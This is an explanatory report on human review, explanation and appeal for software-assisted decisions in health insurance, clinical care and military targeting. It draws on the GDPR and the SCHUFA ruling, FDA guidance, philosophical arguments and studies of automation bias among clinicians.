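# Human review, explanation and appeal for automated decisions in medicine and military targeting

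## What these decisions are and what the three requirements ask

Legislators, regulators and ethics bodies ask for human review, explanation and appeal when software makes, or nearly makes, a consequential decision, meaning one that seriously affects a person's life, health, liberty or rights. Review means that a person examines the decision, explanation means that somebody can give the reasons for it, and appeal means that anyone it affects can have it reconsidered. People ask for the same safeguards in credit, hiring and policing, but wrong decisions in medicine and military targeting can also kill people.

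Suppose a patient is relearning to walk in a nursing facility after a stroke, and a private insurer pays for the stay under Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Software predicts how many days of rehabilitation the patient needs, and as the days run out it recommends that payment stop. The treating doctor may disagree but can only recommend care. The insurer's own reviewer, who has the file and the prediction, decides whether to keep paying and signs off on the notice. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) recalled that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had all insisted to Senate investigators that final denials had to come from human reviewers. The two senators added that employees may have been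 pressured to follow the software's recommendations anyway.

In a military example, an intelligence unit feeds satellite images, intercepted calls and old target files into software, which nominates a building as a probable enemy command post. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in November 2023 that the Israeli military was using such a system, called Habsora, or "the Gospel", in Gaza. An analyst checks the nomination. A commander, often with a lawyer's advice, approves or rejects the strike, and an aircrew carries it out. Formally, the commander makes the decision. The people in the building have no part in it and normally don't learn of it until the strike.

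Both programs are decision support systems, which are software that recommends, ranks or predicts while a person formally decides. An automated decision is one that software makes, or one in which a person adds little to what the software produced. The second kind causes most of the trouble, because a system sold as decision support produces automated decisions once its users stop contributing anything.

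### The path of each decision

A coverage decision usually starts with prior authorization, in which an insurer decides, before care begins, whether it will pay. The treating doctor submits a proposed course of treatment through an online portal or by fax, and the insurer's staff judge medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the care requested. Software can assist with this review. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, a UnitedHealthcare committee voted in April 2021 to use "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization," which had shortened the average review by six to ten minutes in tests but still required a doctor or nurse to verify the evidence. If the insurer refuses, the patient can ask it to reconsider. If it upholds the refusal, the case goes to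 an outside reviewer and potentially to a judge. Approval can also end during a stay, when the insurer issues a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage like the one the stroke patient receives. The patient can appeal that notice directly to an independent review organization, but the deadline is short. A patient who wins can still receive another notice, and Blumenthal and Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare how often and how soon that happens.

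The targeting cycle is the process by which a military chooses objectives, identifies and checks targets, attacks them and assesses the results. United States joint doctrine divides it into six phases. A commander first sets objectives and guidance. Staff then develop and rank targets, which includes checking what a building is and whether the law permits an attack on it. Planners work out which weapons would achieve the effect and what harm civilians would suffer. The commander then approves targets and assigns forces. The assigned unit plans the mission, confirms the target again and attacks. Finally, analysts assess the result, which informs the next round. For targets that appear at short notice, crews use a compressed version (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) that may last minutes. Software that nominates buildings is used in target development, early in the cycle, and several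 human steps follow. An autonomous weapon system, which once activated selects and attacks targets without further human action, takes over the steps at the end.

How many errors those remaining human steps can catch depends partly on the software's output. At an expert panel that Woodcock (2023) summarised in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, the engineer Gregor Pavlin distinguished systems that improve a picture of the situation, for instance by detecting objects in satellite images, from those that suggest actions. Detected objects pass through people who can notice an error, but Pavlin argued that this human buffer is much smaller for suggested actions.

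### What each requirement asks

Human review means that a person with the power to change a decision examines it, before or after it takes effect. Institutions sometimes have people examine decisions without giving them that power. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a British example. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but its members could only examine the system and comment on it. They had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so their work was not review in this sense.

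Authority alone is also not enough. Neil Davison, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross who spoke on the panel that Woodcock summarised, asked whether the user of a military system has time to consider its output and the information needed to make the judgments the law requires. The same questions apply to a nurse reviewing a queue of insurance files. The EDPS accordingly calls oversight "meaningful" only when it improves the quality of decisions, not when it is a procedural formality.

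Timing changes what a reviewer can achieve. The EDPS concentrates on oversight while a system is running, because an operator can then still intervene before the output takes effect. *Human Review of Automated Decision*, which discusses decisions that use data about people's mental health, instead treats review as something affected people should be able to request after a decision. Insurers can offer both, since they can restart a payment they stopped last week, although the patient may have lost a week of therapy. Only review before a strike can save anyone from it. Afterwards, nobody can reverse the harm, and what remains is investigation and redress for those affected, such as an admission, compensation or prosecution.

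Review beforehand takes two forms, which specialists call having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches the system and can stop it. If the person is busy or unsure, the action doesn't happen in the first case but goes ahead in the second. An insurer's doctors are in the loop if they sign every denial, and on the loop if software sends the denials automatically and a doctor can recall any of them before evening. The operator of a drone that attacks its chosen vehicle unless told to abort is also on the loop. Approval is usually the stricter arrangement, but someone who must approve several hundred items a day may give each one less thought than someone who watches a single system, ready to stop it.

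An explanation is an account of why a decision was made, given to someone who needs it to act, check or object. Whether it is adequate depends on who needs it. The stroke patient needs to know which fact about the recovery persuaded the insurer in order to dispute it. The insurer's reviewer needs to know what the prediction is based on and when it tends to fail. A commander needs to know why the software picked this building and how old the evidence is, and will have less time than either of them to absorb the answer. Jurriaan van Diggelen, another of the panelists in Woodcock's summary, said that users who cannot explain the output may follow it blindly, but that too much explanation leaves them no time to consider it.

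An appeal is a procedure by which the affected person can have a decision reconsidered and reversed. An institution can review a decision on its own schedule and without that person's knowledge, but an appeal starts with the person, who must know that there was a decision, have some idea of the grounds, and still be able to benefit from a reversal. Appeal therefore depends on both explanation and human review. Without an explanation, the person has to guess what to contest, and if the same software decides the appeal with no human review, very little is reconsidered.

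### Supporting a decision and making one

Much of the law and most institutional policies depend on whether software makes a decision or merely supports one. There are at least two ways to make this distinction, and they classify the same system differently.

One way to distinguish decision-making systems from decision support systems is to look at what the software connects to. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law on the same panel, called a system decision-making if it can link data processing to the use of force, whether or not a human has a role in between. A decision support system needs a human to turn its output into action. By this test, the software that nominates buildings is always decision support, however closely commanders follow it, and an armed drone that waits for an operator's permission is a decision-making system. The test is easy to apply, but it doesn't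 account for how much the human contributes.

The other way is to look at how far people rely on the output. This is difficult because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It affects even people with full authority to disagree, so a signature on a decision is weak evidence that anyone examined it.

According to the EDPS, decision support can become automation in practice. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS considers a process to be in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and says organizations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume that this is the case. It does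 not class all decision support as automated decision-making. Careful reviewers would also agree frequently with a good tool, so agreement rates cannot show whether people are reviewing its outputs or merely accepting them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found a way around that problem in a case about credit. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender had turned down an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German company that computes the probability that a person will repay. When OQ asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method but refused, citing trade secrecy, to disclose the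 factors and their weights. It also maintained that only its customers made decisions about contracts.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22(1) of the GDPR to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. No one disputed that a computer produced the score, but a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that it was doubtful whether a score is a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score is insufficient. It held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays "a determining role".

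Their main reason was that the opposite reading would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to tell applicants anything about the logic of the score. The bank might have to, but it generally could not because it does not have that information.

The judges held that the decision is made before any bank employee has seen the file, so the quality of that employee's review does not affect the classification. They did not accuse the bank's staff of rubber-stamping. The classification depends on how strongly the later decision draws on the score. The judges named no threshold, and reliance on the score in "almost all cases" is easy to classify. A case in which the reviewer departs from the software one time in five would be much harder for a court to decide.

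The SCHUFA ruling applies to this report's two cases only by analogy, because the GDPR does not govern military operations or American insurers' decisions about American patients. The analogy is close for insurance, where one company often produces the prediction and another issues the decision. The Senate subcommittee's staff describe a sample case from a January 2022 presentation in which a care coordinator at naviHealth, which UnitedHealthcare's parent company owns, completes an algorithm called nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient still in hospital. Humana, a competing insurer, has also contracted with naviHealth since 2017, and under its internal policies contractors appeared to have more latitude than its own staff in using predictive technology. The analogy is looser for targeting, because analysts and commanders belong to one organization and no outsider has a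 right to the information. But if commanders strike nearly every building that the software nominates, then by the ruling's reasoning the nomination would count as the decision.

### The legal and ethical texts

Article 22(3) of the GDPR is the closest thing to a binding statement of the three requirements. Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions with serious effects unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must give the person at least the rights "to obtain human intervention", to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorizes such decisions must contain suitable safeguards, which the CJEU read as including the same rights. In medicine, Article 22(4) also prohibits basing decisions under these exceptions on health data unless the person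 has explicitly consented or a substantial public interest, laid down in law, justifies it.

Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but it is part of the GDPR's preamble, which helps with interpretation but is not binding by itself. Article 15(1)(h) uses weaker words, entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU strengthened that provision in February 2025. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts the case, in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives such a customer a genuine right to an explanation.

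Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that it shifted Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, proposed a compromise that preserved the prohibition (*Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). Its May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) kept the rights to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision, but widened the contract exception so that a company could use it even where a human could have taken the decision. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize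 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026), so the original Article 22 still applied at that point.

For medicine, the World Health Organization published six principles in its 2021 guidance *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. Under the principle of protecting autonomy, humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. Another principle is that AI should be transparent, explainable and intelligible. The principle on responsibility and accountability calls for ways for people harmed by an algorithm's decisions to question them and obtain redress. The principles therefore cover human review, explanation and appeal, but they are guidance for governments and companies and give patients no right they could enforce in court.

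UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021, comes closest to covering both medicine and warfare in one sentence. It allows people to hand over control in limited contexts for the sake of efficacy, but states that ultimate responsibility stays with humans and that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The recommendation does not bind states, and "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions. It also does not define ceding, so a government whose commanders sign for every strike can say that it has ceded nothing, regardless of what the commanders knew when they signed. Diplomats have argued over much the same gap in discussing meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must have real and informed control over the use of force.

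## The moral arguments for review, explanation and appeal

The GDPR and the WHO and UNESCO texts list safeguards but contain little argument for them. Philosophers and legal scholars have offered four main arguments: reviewers correct errors, institutions owe people reasons they can use to run their lives, institutions owe people a hearing, and somebody must be answerable for the result. These arguments support different requirements, and better software weakens some more than others. The error-correction argument holds only if reviewers catch mistakes. People could still have a claim to reasons and a hearing even if the software were always right.

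### Correcting errors

The argument from error is that people should review software's decisions because software sometimes makes mistakes that do serious harm, and a reviewer can catch some of them, often by learning something that was missing from the data. This argument holds only if reviewers prevent more harm than they cause by overturning correct decisions, and if the gain is worth their time. Appeals also help, since the affected person is often the first to know about a mistake, as do explanations that make mistakes easier to spot.

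*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks such stories mislead because they leave out cases in which reviewers replace correct decisions with wrong ones. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, dropped software that was good at finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer. Several studies found that predictions became less accurate when probation officers overrode risk scores. Huq also points to federal sentencing, where the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled,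 after the Supreme Court freed judges from binding guidelines in 2005. This is weaker evidence because, as Huq acknowledges, a disparity is not by itself an error.

The argument that review reduces errors depends on reviewers correcting more errors than they add. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong. If reviewers examine every decision and wrongly reverse 1 percent of the 9,500 correct ones, they add 95 errors. They must then correct more than 95 of the 500 wrong decisions to reduce the total.

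| Share of wrong decisions caught | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| 19 percent | 95 | 95 | 500 |
| 15 percent | 75 | 95 | 520 |

In general, let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *r* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if *ce* is greater than *r*(1 − *e*). This condition is harder to meet when the software is more accurate. If only 100 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, the same reviewers would wrongly reverse 99 of the 9,900 correct ones, and they would have to catch all 100 errors to reduce the total.

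The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. If all 10,000 decisions are an insurer's denials, every error that reviewers remove is a wrongful denial and every error they add is an unnecessary payment. Even reviewers who catch only 15 percent of wrongful denials do more good than harm if a wrongful denial is at least 27 percent worse than an unnecessary payment, and for the stroke patient it may be many times worse. A reviewer who can only cancel strikes will likewise sometimes spare a lawful target and sometimes save a family. Huq replies that reversing a correct decision always leaves someone worse off. An undeserved benefit may use up money that a needier person should have had, and a spared target may later kill soldiers.

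The catch rate also depends on the software. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of software. Recruiters with 85 percent accurate software did worse than those with 75 percent accurate software because they put in less effort. So *c* may fall as *e* falls.

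Buijsman, a philosopher at TU Delft, recommends giving people a different job. At one health insurer, software scores incoming claims, and the company automatically pays those with high scores. An employee treats the rest as complicated cases that need attention, judges them without the software's help, and approves many of them. The employee has no recommended denial to defer to, and a person considers every claim before the company refuses it.

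### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure a government decision needs. George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. According to LexPlug's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a case brief, a state agency sent him a questionnaire in March 1972 and he replied that his condition had not improved. The government ended his benefits anyway, without first holding a hearing. The Court ruled against him six to two, although in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments. The majority regarded written medical reports as a fairly reliable basis for judging disability, and a claimant who won a later hearing would receive back pay.

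Under the test, a court considers three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that existing procedures will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would require.

The test rests on the Due Process Clause, which restrains governments, so it does not automatically bind a private insurer. It can still guide thinking about the stroke patient. The patient's interest is large because retroactive payment would not restore a lost month of therapy. Under the second factor, a doctor who examines the patient could add a good deal, while a second employee who reads the same file and prediction would probably add little. The third factor covers the reviewers' salaries and the cost of keeping the patient in the facility until they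 decide. The Court assigned no weights to the factors, so two judges could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to require a hearing.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Huq quotes, objected soon after the ruling that the Court treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. If software never made mistakes, the second factor would be zero and the government would owe nobody a hearing, which many people find hard to accept.

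### Reasons that people can use

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases this right on an interest that does not depend on the error rate. For Vredenburgh, a right is a limit on what decision-makers may do. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

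People have an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan their conduct around them, and hold decision-makers to account for their mistakes. This interest is weighty when institutions have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. A state cannot fairly punish people who had no chance to learn the law, even if it punishes only those who broke it. Opaque software threatens this interest, although Vredenburgh notes that bureaucracies were opaque long before computers.

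Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that giving people evidence of mistreatment would not be enough. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for every low-skill job he applied for in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have such a father and would learn nothing from a bare score. They need to know why the employer considered the score relevant.

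The usual objection to a right to explanation is that a simple explanation of complicated software may be false, an accurate one may be unintelligible, and one tailored to each person would cost too much. Vredenburgh replies that people mainly need the general rules, the reasons for them, and some idea of what would satisfy those rules, along with free expert help like that given by welfare caseworkers. The Australian government, for example, looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could contest their debts without knowing how the software had handled their own file. For high-stakes procedures that distribute harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would prohibit software that leaves people no opportunity to understand the rules.

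Later critics doubt that this establishes a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) accept that self-advocacy matters but argue that explanations support it only if they are true and can be independently checked. They argue that meeting both conditions makes open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way, less accurate. They therefore base the duty to explain, where it exists, on legality, fairness and trust. Their objection seems stronger for a doctor's diagnosis than for an insurer's denial of coverage, since an insurer can state its criteria in advance.

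The argument from self-advocacy mainly supports explanation. It also supports appeal because, as Vredenburgh points out, explaining why the state refused a benefit does not overturn the refusal. The argument does not require a human to make the original decision. It also offers little to people in a building that a commander is about to strike, because they cannot act on reasons they never receive. Survivors may have a use for those reasons afterward.

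### A hearing

According to another tradition, an institution with power over people owes them more than the right result. It must treat them as having standing to speak, by telling them about the decision and letting them present evidence and arguments to somebody who can change it. Software that takes in a file and returns an answer does neither. Buijsman quotes Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who write that defendants must have this opportunity "even if this is not necessary to reach the right result". The argument supports appeal directly, and explanation to the extent that a person needs it to prepare an appeal.

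American administrative law traditionally had two procedures, one for deciding individual cases after notice and a hearing, and one for making general rules after public comment. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that automated systems merge the two. A programmer who turns a benefits policy into code may change the policy slightly, without public comment, and the code then applies the altered rule to everyone. A hearing officer who finds the mistake may correct that case without fixing the code. Citron concludes that the old procedures cannot solve this problem and proposes a partly inquisitorial remedy, in which officials look for faults in the system themselves instead of waiting for the people it affects to complain.

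American proposals for regulating AI concentrated on checking whole systems in advance. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should also have a right to contest automated decisions. They model this right on due process but adapt it to automation.

Huq doubts that taking part has enough value of its own to justify a right to a human decision. Many legal processes give people no personal role, and those that do are often formal and baffling. A human hearing can also be degrading if a hurried official, who perhaps dislikes the claimant, goes through their failings in front of others. An impersonal machine might better preserve the claimant's dignity. This is a good objection to making everyone face a human decision-maker, but a much weaker one to a right of appeal, because anyone who prefers the machine's verdict can choose not to appeal.

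Huq also concedes in a footnote that there may be no full answer to the claim that a state's legitimacy depends on letting citizens take part in decisions about themselves. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2024) defends the related position that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would either sign the recommended decision or revise it, and the department would investigate any disagreement. Claimants would still get to speak, but the hearing could lose much of its point, because the referee might spend only five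 minutes considering what they said and would have a reason to avoid disagreeing with the software. If people are owed a hearing, someone with authority has to consider what they said. This argument therefore supports human review of appeals, even where it doesn't support human review of every initial decision.

### Somebody who can answer

People seriously harmed by an institution can reasonably demand that someone justify the decision, admit fault or accept the consequences. Software can do none of these things. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that asking for reasons treats the source of a decision as a rational being, which software is not. Taylor compares blaming software to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. A person must therefore be able to answer for the decision, and can do so honestly only if they understood it and had the power to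 change it. This supports review by an identifiable person, an explanation good enough for that person to act on, and redress afterwards. Taylor instead concludes that a right to explanation requires something of automated systems that they may be unable to give.

One objection is that many people are already answerable. Executives bought the software, engineers chose its data and officials set its thresholds. Huq argues that their reasons are built into every decision the software makes. Adding a reviewer might make matters worse, because people could then blame a junior employee for a system that the employee had no way to question.

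These people can answer for adopting the software and for its overall error rate, but they usually cannot explain why it stopped a particular patient's therapy. Buijsman warns that if the system is opaque, the person who relied on it will point to the software, and nobody can then explain the output. Buijsman proposes using software earlier in the process. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, who bases it on the test results and can defend it without mentioning the software. The same worry is greater for autonomous weapons, where some philosophers claim there is a responsibility gap, in which nobody could fairly be blamed for a wrongful killing.

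### Huq's case against a general right to a human decision

Huq's article concerns decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on bail and welfare. Huq considers arguments from accuracy, the interests of the affected person, the way a state ought to act, and effects on society, and finds that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. Huq would instead let people sue to enforce a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", and would have officials improve faulty software for everybody.

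The case against human review also applies to a narrow right of appeal, open only to people whom the software refused by a small margin. Huq expects who appeals to depend more on wealth, education and confidence than on whether the decision was wrong, and expects some appellants to mislead the reviewer. The law often specifies in advance which facts are relevant, as a speed limit does, so nothing else an appellant says can matter. If a missing fact matters in many cases, adding it to the software helps more people than considering it one appeal at a time. Individual appeals also take up time that could be spent testing the system.

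Free advocates of the kind Vredenburgh proposes would reduce the advantage of the confident and well-off, though they would cost money. The point about fixed rules applies poorly to medical necessity, an open-ended standard under which a new test result or a fall in the bathroom can change the answer. Huq replies that software applying a standard to thousands of cases will in effect turn it into rules, but those rules could still miss the unusual patient. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. Auditors can therefore use appeals to learn where to look, but an institution with a fixed budget still has to choose how much to spend on testing and how much on appeals.

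Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that arguments comparing algorithms with humans on the basis of human failings overlook the special emotional and moral considerations involved in judging people. That may be true of some decisions, but it does not show that a hurried reviewer takes those considerations into account.

Scholars do not agree that there should be a general right to a human decision. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers want to require a human in the loop despite evidence that automation works well in fields including health care and national security. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should find other ways to foster human agency. Neither conclusion would rule out explanation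 or appeal, since a patient could have both after a decision that software made alone.

Huq makes a partial exception for decisions that assign blame. If a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, but a friend who walks past can see whether it is. Statistical evidence like the owner's is good enough for predictions, such as how long a stroke patient will need therapy. Penalties based on it don't deter, however, because they don't depend on what the person did. Whether a building is a command post is a question of fact, but commanders strike to gain a military advantage, not to assign blame, so the exception doesn't clearly cover their strikes.

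Another of Huq's concessions applies more directly to war. Automation makes power easier to use, and requiring a human step slows its use. Huq allows that, for drones that could kill without human involvement, there might be an obligation to keep a person in the loop if doing so reduced the number of lethal attacks without seriously harming the war effort. That obligation would not depend on the person judging targets better than the software.

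## Human review of medical decisions

Two kinds of people review software-assisted medical decisions. In a clinic or hospital, the reviewer is usually the doctor or nurse using the software, who has a professional duty to the patient. At an insurer, the reviewer works for the company that must pay for any care it approves. Both may hold the same license and see the same prediction about a stroke patient. But a clinician who accepts bad advice may give too much treatment or too little, while an insurer's reviewer who accepts a bad recommendation to refuse care saves the employer money each time. Clinicians have financial motives too, but many American doctors earn more by providing more care.

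### The clinician as reviewer

American law gives software companies a reason to leave room for a clinician's judgment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and much medical software counts as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support systems that meet four criteria:

1. the software does not analyze medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat;
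2. it works from medical information, such as test results and treatment guidelines;
3. it supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgment;
4. it enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 29 to replace a version from three weeks earlier. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers tell users in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected values in the individual patient's data. The FDA expects an adequate account even of proprietary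 software, which would be more information than SCHUFA gave OQ.

Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons, and the FDA notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program estimated the risk over the next 24 hours, it would remain a regulated device.

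The exemption in effect replaces the regulator's review with the clinician's. If the clinician skips that review, perhaps nobody outside the company has done one. Yet the fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so meeting it does not require evidence that clinicians review anything. A family doctor with twelve minutes for each patient may never open the recommended information, even if all of it is a click away.

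The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems and also requires human oversight of them. These systems include software in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, software that sorts emergency patients, and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

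Hospitals do not have to comply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, took effect on July 27, 2026. It moved the deadline to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. Until then, European hospitals have to rely on medical device law and doctors' ordinary duties, neither of which was designed for the overseer described in Article 26.

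### Whether clinicians catch bad advice

Both laws rely on an informed clinician to notice when the software is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians do, in a randomized trial in Pakistan. They gave 44 physicians 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically, and then asked them to diagnose six written cases. Half saw ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The other half saw recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. The trial couldn't measure how much the training helped, because every physician had received it, but the training didn't prevent the errors from lowering scores.

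An older experiment with radiologists found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. If those figures carried over to practice, even very experienced radiologists would catch fewer than half of the software's errors.

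These results may not carry over to real products. The product was imaginary, and a real one that gave wrong advice 30 percent of the time would soon lose its users' trust. But Buijsman's recruiters put in less effort when their software was more accurate, so radiologists might be even worse at noticing an error that occurs once a month.

Bad advice can also make clinicians less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped a great deal, but incorrect advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without it. People also defer to software more when its output is harder to check, and explanations do not reliably help. The clinicians who gain most from good advice may be the least able to recognize bad advice. In a 2025 study, *Performance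 of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists, and biased output markedly reduced the gains.

Clinicians can also ignore software that is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, and well above those with access.

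Written cases make the software look better than it would in practice, because somebody has already asked the patient the right questions and left out most of what doesn't matter. The result also doesn't hold in every study. In a randomized trial of rheumatology cases, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model did better than either the model alone or unaided students, though according to the paper few studies have found this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested voice-based advice during simulated appointments, cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they have training or when the software is built into the way they work together. So whether a clinician improves on the software depends a good deal on how the two share the work, and a rule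 that only requires a clinician to be present doesn't specify that.

### Decisions without a clinician

If a clinician's review adds little or makes decisions worse, one option is to let the software act alone. The FDA first allowed this for a diagnosis in 2018, when it authorized IDx-DR, which checks for eye disease caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, without a specialist interpreting the pictures first. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it.

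The specialist who sees the referred patients will discover the false alarms. Nobody examines the patients whom the software clears, so the 13 percent whose disease it misses go home and may wait a year for another test. Using the software may still be worthwhile if many patients would otherwise not be tested. The task is also unusually well suited to autonomous software, because it is narrow, the software has nearly all the relevant information, and researchers can check its answers against those of experts.

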